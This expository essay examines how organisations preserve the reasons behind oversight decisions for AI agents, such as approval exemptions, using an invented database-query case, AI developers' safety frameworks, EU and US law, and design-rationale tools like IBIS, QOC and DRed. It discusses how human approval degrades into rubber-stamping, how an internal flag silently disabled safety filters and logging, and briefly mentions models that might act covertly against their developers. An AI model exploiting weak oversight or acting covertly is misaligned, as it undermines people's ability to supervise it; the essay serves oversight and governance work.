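# Preserving the reasons behind AI oversight decisions when staff change

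## Oversight decisions about AI agents and the reasons behind them

An oversight decision is a judgment about how an organisation supervises an AI agent, such as what the agent may do without asking, what staff monitor, or which actions are exempt from checks. Organisations that run agents make these decisions all the time, and many are recorded only as a line in a settings file. The people who made them move to other teams or employers. A successor, meaning anyone who inherits responsibility for a decision without having taken part in it, then finds that the setting still works but nobody can explain it. This problem predates AI. Software teams, engineers, hospitals and public administrations have long tried to preserve the reasons for decisions after the people who made them leave, and most of the evidence on what helps comes from them.

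### What an agent is and how people supervise it

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents, says that most can to some degree plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal set by a user. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that handles a worker's receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photograph, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy. Anthropic divides such an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use,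 and the environment of files and systems it can reach. People can set limits at each part.

Safeguards are technical or procedural measures that limit or check an AI agent. An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's consent before certain actions. A permission limit denies the agent any access to a tool or a set of data. A monitor, which may itself be an agent, watches what happens and raises alerts. Escalation rules determine who handles an alert and whether the agent must stop in the meantime. An exemption is a decision not to apply a safeguard to certain actions, systems or people.

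How closely people oversee agents varies widely. IMDA's range runs from a person who reviews every action to one who only audits afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 80% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the company's public programming interface came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified each call separately, so the figures miss any review that customers carry out further downstream. The same study found that manual approval becomes less common with experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, though the experienced users also interrupted it more often.

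Each of these arrangements requires a decision. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT request before its ticketing agent went live. The scores covered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent now handles password resets on its own, subject to biweekly audits of a sample. It may diagnose a failed connection between systems but needs an engineer's approval to fix it, and it does not handle production deployments or security changes. Other organisations have to decide which alerts can wait, what the agent should do when no approver responds, and which later changes should prompt a review of these decisions.

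### An exemption for database queries

In this invented case, a company uses an AI agent to maintain its internal systems. At first, a person has to approve each query the agent sends to a copy of the company's main database. The reviewers approve almost every query. The queries are read-only, so they cannot alter data, and the copy holds no personal data. The company therefore exempts read-only queries to the copy from human approval. Three years later, the copy holds personal data, but the exemption is still in force and everyone who approved it has left.

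Approval rates like that are ordinary. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all the commands may have been harmless, or people may have stopped reading them. IMDA treats a low rate of human refusals as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and an Anthropic experiment gives that suspicion some support. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a prepared environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests.

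Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers were also not guarding their own systems, so real reviewers may do better. Even so, the finding complicates the invented company's reasoning, because a near-total approval rate could have reflected either the queries or the reviewers. The approval counts alone couldn't show which, and a successor would want to know whether the people who granted the exemption had looked into it.

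### Setting, log, record and rationale

The setting in force is the configuration that governs the agent today. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, it consists largely of rules that allow an action, deny it, or require the agent to ask first. When a user answers a request to run a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a standing rule that normally covers every later session in the same code repository. On most requests, users can explain their decision in a comment to the agent when they approve or refuse a single action, but the options that save a rule take no comment. The reason for a standing exemption therefore goes unrecorded unless somebody writes it down elsewhere, for instance beside the change in a version-control system. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one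 standing rule for shell commands.

The database company's log would list each query, its time and the account behind any approval. From a certain date, it would also list queries with no approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends much more detailed logs, covering inputs, tool calls, outputs and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. A company that followed this advice in full could know why the agent ran a particular query but not why people had stopped checking its queries.

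Even complete records would not fully preserve the reasons behind an oversight decision. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends one after a user confirms it in the chat window, but the server that issues formal authorizations has none for that email. An auditor can learn what the agent could do from its configuration, and what it did from the records of the run. The auditor can also establish that somebody confirmed the email under a particular account, but not what that person understood or intended, even with every record present. If records cannot show this for a single click, they are even less able to show it for an exemption that several people agreed on in a meeting.

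A successor at the database company could thus find out that read-only queries run without review, when this began, how often reviewers had approved them before, and perhaps whose account changed the rule. The successor could not find out that the absence of personal data had mattered to the decision, or whether anyone had proposed exempting only certain tables, proposed reviewing a sample of queries afterwards, or worried that the contents of the copy might change.

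Those missing items belong to the rationale, which is the reasons for a decision, including the alternatives rejected, the assumptions made and the doubts that remained. A decision record is a document that states one decision and its rationale. Some formats record the decision but leave out the rationale. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents across many systems, separates audit records from ordinary logs and treats a human decision as evidence worth keeping. Its fields for such a decision are the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. A reader could use these to reconstruct who agreed to the exemption and what information they were given, but not why they found it sufficient. IMDA goes further for high-risk actions and suggests that organisations can require a written justification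 before a person approves or rejects one. That helps with single actions, but once an exemption takes effect, nobody approves the actions it covers, so there is no approval step at which to require a justification.

A record can also misstate the reason for a decision. Suppose people granted the exemption because there were too few reviewers, and a manager later wrote that they granted it because the queries were harmless. The manager's explanation would be a post hoc rationalization, a reason given after a decision that was not the actual reason for it. The record would read well but lack fidelity, since it would not truthfully report how and why people made the decision.

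Most settings do not need such a document. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) offers a usable boundary. It calls a matter unsettled when neither inspecting the thing in question nor mechanically applying an agreed rule decides it, and holds that an ordinary event log is enough where nothing was unsettled. If company policy already forbids agents to delete backups, for example, a log entry is enough for the rule that blocks deletion. The database exemption needed more, because someone had to judge how high an approval rate must be, or how clean a database, before people may stop looking. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome of such decisions but less often the step between them: which rule someone applied, to which material, and with what limits. He gives no survey figures, but the observation fits the formats above.

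### What a successor needs the reason for

The most common use of these reasons is probably to justify leaving the exemption in place. A successor needs to know the original grounds to check that they still hold, and in this case one no longer does. IMDA advises organisations to define which changes trigger a fresh review, including model updates, tool modifications and shifts in the business context. An engineer who loads new tables into a database copy may not recognise this as such a change unless somebody has explained that the exemption depended on what the copy contained. Even a good written record would by now have suffered some decay, meaning a loss of value because its facts, links or assumptions no longer hold, but it would at least let a reader see which assumption had failed.

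To narrow the exemption, the company needs to know more precisely what worried the people who made the decision. If personal data was their only serious worry, the company could restore approval for the affected tables and leave the rest as they are. That would not be enough if they also doubted whether the agent could be trusted with large extractions of any kind. Repealing the exemption entirely may bring back the problem it solved. Perhaps reviewers had faced so many harmless requests that they were missing the harmful ones, in which case sending every query back to them would make them miss harmful requests again.

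Sometimes the successor has to defend the decision to an auditor, a regulator or a customer whose data the agent has read. The exemption may have been reasonable when the company granted it and indefensible a year later, but the company can argue this only if it can show what its people knew at the time. A record for this purpose should be legible, meaning that a successor who has only the record and the items it cites can understand it. The decision should also be contestable, meaning that people can challenge it on stated grounds, through a stated route, to someone who can change it. Brandes sets a similar standard, under which a reader can explain a decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it.

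### Where an organisation keeps its past

Organisational memory is what an organisation retains from its past in people, routines, structures, tools and files. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson gave the classic account of it in the *Academy of Management Review* in 1991. More than 300 other articles had cited theirs by the time Anderson and Sun published *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* in 2010. Walsh and Ungson focused on information from an organisation's history that can affect its present decisions, and they located it in five places inside the organisation and one outside. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the invented company.

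| Place | What it retains | What might remain of the database exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | People's own recollections | The argument, the doubts and the options turned down, until the people leave |
| Culture | Shared language and ways of seeing problems | A general belief that read-only access is harmless |
| Routines (Walsh and Ungson's "transformations") | Procedures and systems that turn inputs into outputs | A script that installs the exemption on every new server |
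| Structure | Roles and the expectations attached to them | A post whose holder may change approval rules |
| Workplace (their "ecology") | The physical setting of the work | Reviewers who sit near the database team and hear about changes to the copy |
| Outside archives | What others hold about the organisation | An auditor's file, or a former employee who still answers the telephone |

In this example, the script and the job description would keep the exemption going for years without recording any reason for it. Something like a reason would survive in the culture, but without its conditions. Individuals hold the full argument, and they can leave. Walsh and Ungson's account is a theory, and the word "memory" somewhat overstates what organisations do, since a company remembers something only if particular people store it, maintain it and think to look for it.

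Sune and Fernandez (2009), in *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*, interviewed 30 lecturers in one university department about 33 changes of teaching staff. A newcomer typically spent four times the usual preparation time in the first semester and needed at least three semesters to master a subject. The burden was lighter where the course coordinator had written down and standardised the materials and procedures. The study is small and concerns how to do a job, but it gives some support to the idea that written material reduces the disruption from turnover. An inherited exemption is a harder case in one respect, because the database agent keeps running its queries and gives nobody cause to ask about it, whereas a new lecturer notices at once that something is missing.

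There are six main views on how to preserve the reasons behind oversight decisions. Some people want to record every option, objection and reply, because nobody can predict which of them a successor will need. Others favour short records, because busy staff will write and read a page about the most important decisions but little more. A third group would rely on handovers, overlapping service and shared routines, because much of what experienced staff know is hard to write down. A fourth view is that each reason should be kept next to the safeguard setting it explains, with a review date, so that whoever changes the setting sees the reason. A fifth is that records should be written for an outsider who may dispute the decision, and should set out its grounds, its limits and how to appeal. The newest proposal is to write down very little and have AI recover the reasons from code, messages and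 logs when somebody asks.

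## What AI developers and the law now keep on record

AI developers and lawmakers already require some written records of how people supervise AI. Most of these requirements concern whether to release or use a powerful model, and few cover everyday decisions about what a particular agent may do. Probably no AI-specific rule would cover the invented company with its database exemption.

The law can require logs more easily than it can require the reasons for decisions. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive record-keeping, which is automatic, from active record-keeping, which needs a person to enter information. Lawmakers can secure automatic logs by regulating how companies build software, but recording reasons depends on staff being willing to write them down. The paper's survey of 100 practitioners found evidence that some employees resist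 record-keeping imposed on them.

### The developers' own rules

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for judging and limiting the most severe risks from its strongest models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and whether its plans can go ahead. They base these decisions on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues, and the two decision-makers receive both. Once they approve a report, they must send it, their decisions and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public receives a redacted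 version.

The report must explain whether and why the benefits of the models justify the risks. It must also review decisions since the previous report to use significantly riskier models inside the company, describe how people made those decisions, and discuss whether they still appear reasonable. A successor would find that review useful, although an explanation written months after a decision can become an after-the-fact rationalization. Internal dissent reaches the board with the other criticism, but nobody has to answer it and the public does not see it. The policy does not require the company to list rejected options, and it sets no retention period for drafts or criticism. Employees who believe the company has broken the policy may report this anonymously, and the company must investigate and document what it finds.

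Anthropic sometimes records more than its policy requires. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) on eight numbered claims. It also lists ways the case could fail, for instance if models are better at covert action than the company believes. In a critical commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if its claim about covert action were false. A successor could recheck such an argument claim by claim.

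At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The technology news site The Decoder describes these reports as the basis for approving new models. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to document the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary and report suspected breaches. The documented reasoning need not include dissenting members' views or the options they preferred.

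Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version of September 2025, relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The safety case preserves reasons and evidence, but the framework does not provide for recording dissent or discarded options, and outsiders have no right to read the case.

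AI developers now also write documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic (2026) lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework beside its scaling policy. Anyone reconstructing a decision at either company may therefore have to work out which document governed it.

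### A threshold that Anthropic declared met

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under its policy, the company meets the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold. In a year at the doubled rate, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

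Outsiders can follow much of how the company arrived at this definition. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that an earlier wording could have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, so the April version specified progress in capabilities. In July, the company excluded steady or slowing progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

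The determination came in an amended prospectus on 10 November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based it on expectations of future models and the company's overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes that model's safety assessment, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A successor who found only one could easily misunderstand the company's position.

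Outside reviewers supply some of the missing argument. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The group had seen extensive private data, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and reported that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret much of it.

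These documents show what Anthropic decided, which rule it applied, why it had changed that rule, and what general kind of evidence it relied on. They also show that qualified reviewers thought an earlier date plausible. But outsiders cannot use the public record to test the forecast or to learn who inside the company objected and what they said.

The determination may be open to challenge through a full external review, which Anthropic must obtain when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed this threshold. Because the company based its determination on future models, the wording leaves doubt about whether that duty has begun. In a full review, the policy lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's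 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the company made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

OpenAI publicly explained a comparable decision much sooner. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. People have little time to misremember a reason that is written down within a day, but an outsider would still need the test results and the experts' arguments to challenge it.

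### A commitment that Anthropic replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced this unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

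Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also retains some conditional commitments, such as delaying development as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

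An outsider can thus compare the old and new texts, read the official reason, and identify a prediction it depends on. The public documents do not show which intermediate options the company considered, such as keeping the pause for certain risks only, or whether any director or trustee opposed the change. As of the May 2026 update, Anthropic's page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which made this change. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to another page for the reasons, so if that link broke, the changelog would no longer lead readers to the explanation.

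In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive model evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It also disclosed at the time that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. Readers who know about both the delay and the rule change can ask whether the stated reason was the whole reason. The commentator thezvi expects developers to change or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A published history can make that suspicion easier to investigate, but it cannot establish the motives of the people involved.

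Anthropic's Roadmap, its list of safety goals, preserves past expectations more directly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the February wording of a goal to match outside testers at finding ways past Anthropic's safeguards, including the target date of January 2027 and the company's "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic completed the goal in October. The company promises to keep past Roadmaps available. It also publishes older versions of its scaling policy, but promises only to keep the current one online.

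### Logs for six months, documents for ten years

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), and override or stop it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the revised dates for these requirements are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

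The Act sets different retention periods for logs and documents:

- **Logs:** Under Articles 19 and 26, providers (who develop a system or have it developed) and deployers (who use it) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Documents:** Under Article 18, providers must keep the technical documentation and certain other papers for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

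Those ten-year documents preserve some of the reasons. Annex IV requires the provider to describe key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, explain certain trade-offs, and assess what human oversight the system needs. Deployers, who often make the everyday oversight decisions, have a lighter duty. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but not to record why they chose one approval rule over another. People can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act, but a poorly explained exemption is not necessarily a breach.

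Even if the Act covered the invented database agent, its owner could have deleted the old approval counts long before the successor looked for them three years later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation would require a record of how the company processes personal data, but not of its reasons for the exemption. The Digital Services Act does require reasons for some decisions, but those decisions are online platforms' restrictions on users.

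Logs are also of little use if an exemption switches them off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a flag meant for internal use disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The flag also disabled the logging of suspicious traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could later investigate what people had done only because it still had the raw transcripts. It searched them with a model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

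A developer can keep a log without giving outsiders access to it. In a letter of 2 September 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released logs the congressman had requested after several cybersecurity incidents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to requiring a full rationale. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For a model that may pose systemic risks, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and describes how the company decided to proceed. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The database company's records could have included a similar condition, such as "valid only while the copy contains no personal data". The public receives at most a summary of the report.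 The code's transparency chapter requires signatories to keep versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model's release, and its safety chapter requires them to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

### Reasons for changing a policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. When developers redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as that protection allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A future investigator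 may therefore be able to see what was withheld from the public, but will find the reason for a decision only if someone recorded it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to keep their full safety protocol, with revision dates, for as long as a model was deployed plus five years. They also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even the test records required by the original version would not have had to explain why the developer considered the results good enough.

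In the table below, "required" means an item is mandatory under the law or the developer's own policy. "Optional" means the record has a natural place for the item, but there is no clear duty to include it. "Absent" means there is neither a natural place for the item nor a clear duty to include it.

| Source | Decision | Reasons | Rejected alternatives | Assumptions | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
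| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Required | Required | Absent | Optional | Required for staff reporting breaches; external review in some cases |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Required | Required | Absent | Optional | Required for staff reporting breaches |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | Required at critical capability levels | Required in the safety case | Absent | Optional | Absent |
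| EU AI Act: logs | Optional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required for breaches of the Act |
| EU AI Act: providers' technical documentation | Required for key design choices | Required | Optional, through the account of trade-offs | Required | Required for breaches of the Act |
| EU AI Act: deployers' choice of oversight arrangements | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required for breaches of the Act |
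| EU code of practice | Required | Required | Absent | Required | Optional, through staff channels |
| California's SB 53, the model for New York's amended act | Required for the framework | Required for material changes to the framework | Absent | Absent | Required for staff in California |

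## Recording the whole argument

The main AI laws and developers' policies do not clearly require anyone to record rejected options. Some researchers on design rationale, the field that studies how to document the reasons behind a design, consider those options essential. They want a team to record every question it debates, the proposed answers, and the arguments for and against each answer, and to do so during the debate rather than afterward.

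### Why record a debate as it happens

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS) in 1970 for planning problems where people disagree, sometimes even about what the problem is. According to *Lessons learnt from experts in design rationale knowledge capture* (Hall, Bermell-Garcia and colleagues, 2017), IBIS was meant both to organise the discussion and to let people understand the decision afterwards.

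Jeff Conklin, who helped build a graphical version called gIBIS in the 1980s, argues that an organisation's long-term memory depends on its groups having a working short-term memory. In his account, summarised in CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, groups get that short-term memory from a map of the discussion on a screen that everyone in the meeting can see. In *Questions, Options, Criteria*, MacLean, Young and colleagues similarly hoped that their own notation, QOC, would help people reason about a design and the consequences of changing it, and would convey the original designers' thinking to later maintainers.

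These researchers all expected recording the argument to take effort. In *Hypermedia support for argumentation-based rationale*, Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) wrote that "effort must be invested at some point in the rationale management lifecycle". If a team skips this work during the debate, its successor has to do it later with less information.

Hall and colleagues interviewed four experts who had each played a major part in developing a different tool for recording rationale. One had found that recording what a group agreed not to do was as useful as recording what it agreed to do. Another wanted to keep people's misconceptions in the record so that anyone who later discovered the truth could mark them as wrong. This second argument applies well to oversight decisions. If the database company's staff wrongly took a near-total approval rate as proof that the queries were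 harmless, their successor needs to know that they believed it. Someone who wrote up the decision a year later, knowing better, would probably leave the belief out. Recording the debate as it happens therefore gives some protection against post hoc rationalization, although people can also conceal their real motives in a meeting.

### The database exemption in two notations

An IBIS map starts with an issue, which is a question. Participants attach positions, which are possible answers, and then arguments for or against each position. Any of these entries can raise a further issue. The invented company's discussion might have produced this map:

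- **Issue:** Must a person approve each read-only query to the database copy?
  - **Position:** Yes, keep approving every query.
    - *For:* A reviewer could stop an unusually large extraction.
    - *Against:* Reviewers approve almost everything, and the volume may be dulling their attention.
  - **Position (accepted):** No, exempt all read-only queries to the copy.
    - *For:* The queries cannot alter data.
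    - *For:* The copy holds no personal data.
      - **Issue (open):** Who will tell the reviewers if that changes?
  - **Position (rejected):** Exempt only queries to listed tables.
    - *For:* New tables would still need approval.
    - *Against:* Somebody would have to maintain the list.
  - **Position (rejected):** Exempt all the queries, but review a sample afterwards.
    - *For:* The sample might reveal misuse.
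    - *Against:* The reviewers have no time.

A record of the unresolved question would probably help a successor most. The group saw that the exemption depended on what the copy contained and asked who would monitor its contents, but never settled on an answer. A short summary of the decision could easily omit that question.

QOC stands for Questions, Options and Criteria. A group states a question, lists the options, and names the criteria that a good answer should meet. It then draws a positive link from an option to each criterion that the option satisfies and a negative link to each one that counts against it. MacLean and colleagues call the result an analysis of the design space, because it describes the chosen design by its relation to plausible alternatives. Put into a table, with a plus for a positive link and a minus for a negative one, the same discussion becomes:

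| Criterion | Approve every query | Exempt all read-only queries | Exempt listed tables only | Exempt all, review a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes no personal data | + | + | + | + |
| Can catch unusual extractions | + | − | − | + |
| Spares the reviewers' time | − | + | + | − |
| Needs no list of tables | + | + | − | + |

Three of the options have three pluses each, so the count does not determine the choice. The company chose the full exemption because it cared most about reviewers' time, and someone would have to add that reason to the table. A worse problem is that every option gets a plus in the first row only because the copy held no personal data on the day of the meeting. Unless someone annotated the row, a successor could assume that the exemption would always earn that plus. In this example, IBIS preserves the assumption better, while QOC makes the trade-off easier to see.

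### What happened when teams tried it

In an early field trial, a software team at NCR, a computer manufacturer, used IBIS on a commercial project. Conklin and KC Burgess Yakemovic, who described the trial in 1990 and 1991, reported that writing out the issues helped the team find design errors early. The evidence comes from a single team and was reported by people with a stake in the method.

Conklin's longest case is the environmental affairs division of Southern California Edison, an electricity company. About 50 people there used QuestMap, a commercial successor to gIBIS, continuously for ten years. They combined it with what Conklin calls dialogue mapping, in which a facilitator draws the map while the group talks. CogNexus Institute, which he founded, describes some of the software's features as powerful but hard for new users to master. Ten years is much longer than most software trials,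 so the case shows that a group can keep the practice going.

It is less clear that the practice spreads. Al Selvin and a colleague at a New York telephone company developed Compendium, a method and program combining IBIS maps with templates for modelling a business process. *The paradox of the “practice level” in collaborative design rationale* (Selvin, 2008) describes hundreds of sessions across dozens of projects. One software team used the approach to manage all its work for about two years. Client groups were happy for Compendium's developers to run sessions, but showed little interest in learning to run them themselves. Several dozen employees took two-day courses, but they typically tried the method in a meeting or two, fell behind the conversation and gave up. By 2008 people had downloaded the free software more than 40,000 times, yet Selvin described growth in the number of people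 able to map a live discussion as "somewhere between slow and nonexistent".

The most widely used tool seems to be DRed, the Design Rationale editor, which Cambridge engineers developed with the aerospace companies Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. Bracewell and Wallace (2003), in *A tool for capturing design rationale*, traced some of the trouble with earlier tools to how they displayed text. One of these, QuestMap, showed each entry as an icon with a short label, so engineers had to compress every argument into five or six words, and a printed map left out the rest. DRed displays the full text of each entry.

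It also gives each entry a status, such as accepted or rejected. Arrows lead from an entry to the others that people should reconsider if its status changes. At the database company, someone who marked "the copy holds no personal data" as false could follow an arrow to the accepted exemption. The person would still have to know the map existed and open it.

Bracewell, Ahmed and Wallace (2004) reported in *DRed and Design Folders* that practising designers "appear surprisingly willing to use it". Questionnaires and telephone interviews in a preliminary evaluation indicated that designers found the tool easy to use and that it helped them structure their work (Aurisicchio, Bracewell and Wallace, 2006, *Evaluation of DRed a way of capturing and structuring engineering processes*).

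Designers' DRed records were fuller than the company's ordinary design reports. Aurisicchio and colleagues compared four DRed folders with four reports that engineers had written after finishing their designs. The folders averaged 2 answers per issue, against 1.5 in the reports, and 2 arguments per answer, against 1. But the researchers had picked those folders for their detail and accuracy, so the comparison favors DRed. In the larger set of folders, designers sometimes linked one answer directly to another and left out the question that connected them, possibly to save time. A reader would know what the designer did next but would have to guess which problem prompted it.

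In *Evaluation of how DRed design rationale is interpreted*, Aurisicchio, Gourtovaia and colleagues (2007) tested whether the maps are easier to read. They gave twelve trainee engineers the same information as either a Word report or a DRed chart and asked them questions about it. According to *DRed*, the University of Cambridge's own account of the tool's impact, people using the charts found information faster and gave more complete answers to questions that required a wide search. The trainees knew that the answers were in the document, whereas a successor often does not know whether the record contains an answer. Laurent Karsenty had earlier tested whether such records contain the answers to later designers' questions, with more mixed results.

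Rolls-Royce then expanded its use of DRed. *Colouring the path to design success*, an article in the trade magazine *Eureka*, reports that the company introduced it to 600 designers in a two-and-a-half-hour course and made it mandatory for all design reviews. In 2008, a manual for designers of the Trent XWB engine recommended it for 19 of the 33 steps in the design process. Engineers also used it to investigate the crash landing of British Airways Flight 38 in 2008 and an engine failure on a Qantas A380 in 2010. The manual's recommendations don't show how many engineers kept good maps. The investigations are stronger evidence, because the engineers chose the tool to help solve an urgent problem.

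### The cost of structure

In *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (1997), Sutcliffe and Ryan watched about twelve software designers use QOC. The designers had a lesson of about twenty minutes, then fifteen minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet. They discussed the notation itself in 31% of their speech segments, requirements such as safety and cost in 29%, and alternative designs in 24%. For example, they argued over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Six of them later rated the notation fairly easy to learn, at an average of 5 out of 7, but gave their diagram only 2.2 for including the relevant options and criteria.

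Eight months later, none of the seven designers the researchers asked had used QOC again. Five said they had lacked the opportunity because they mostly modified existing software, and management had not encouraged them to use it. Because the study was short, and the researchers thought much of the talk about notation probably arose because the method was new, the experiment is only weak evidence that QOC cannot work. It more strongly suggests that a single training session changes little, especially when compared with Rolls-Royce, where managers made the tool compulsory. An AI oversight team also spends much of its time modifying existing rules, so its members might give the same reason for not using QOC.

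Burge (2008), in *Design rationale*, surveyed evaluations of systems for recording design rationale and found that many research projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation. She concluded that researchers still did not know whether the value of rationale justified the effort of collecting it.

In *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall used their experience with many kinds of software to explain why people resist formal structure. They gave four reasons, which would all affect a meeting about an exemption:

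- **Mental effort.** People have to split their thoughts into separate entries, classify and name each entry, and link it to others, all while following the conversation.
- **Tacit knowledge.** An experienced reviewer may feel uneasy about a type of query without being able to put the reason into words, and an unexplained unease fits none of the boxes.
- **Premature structure.** The notation may force people to commit themselves too early. A group that writes "exempt or approve?" at the top of its map may never consider giving the agent less access.
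- **Differences between people and tasks.** A security engineer and a privacy lawyer would organise the same discussion differently, and a successor investigating an incident might need another arrangement again.

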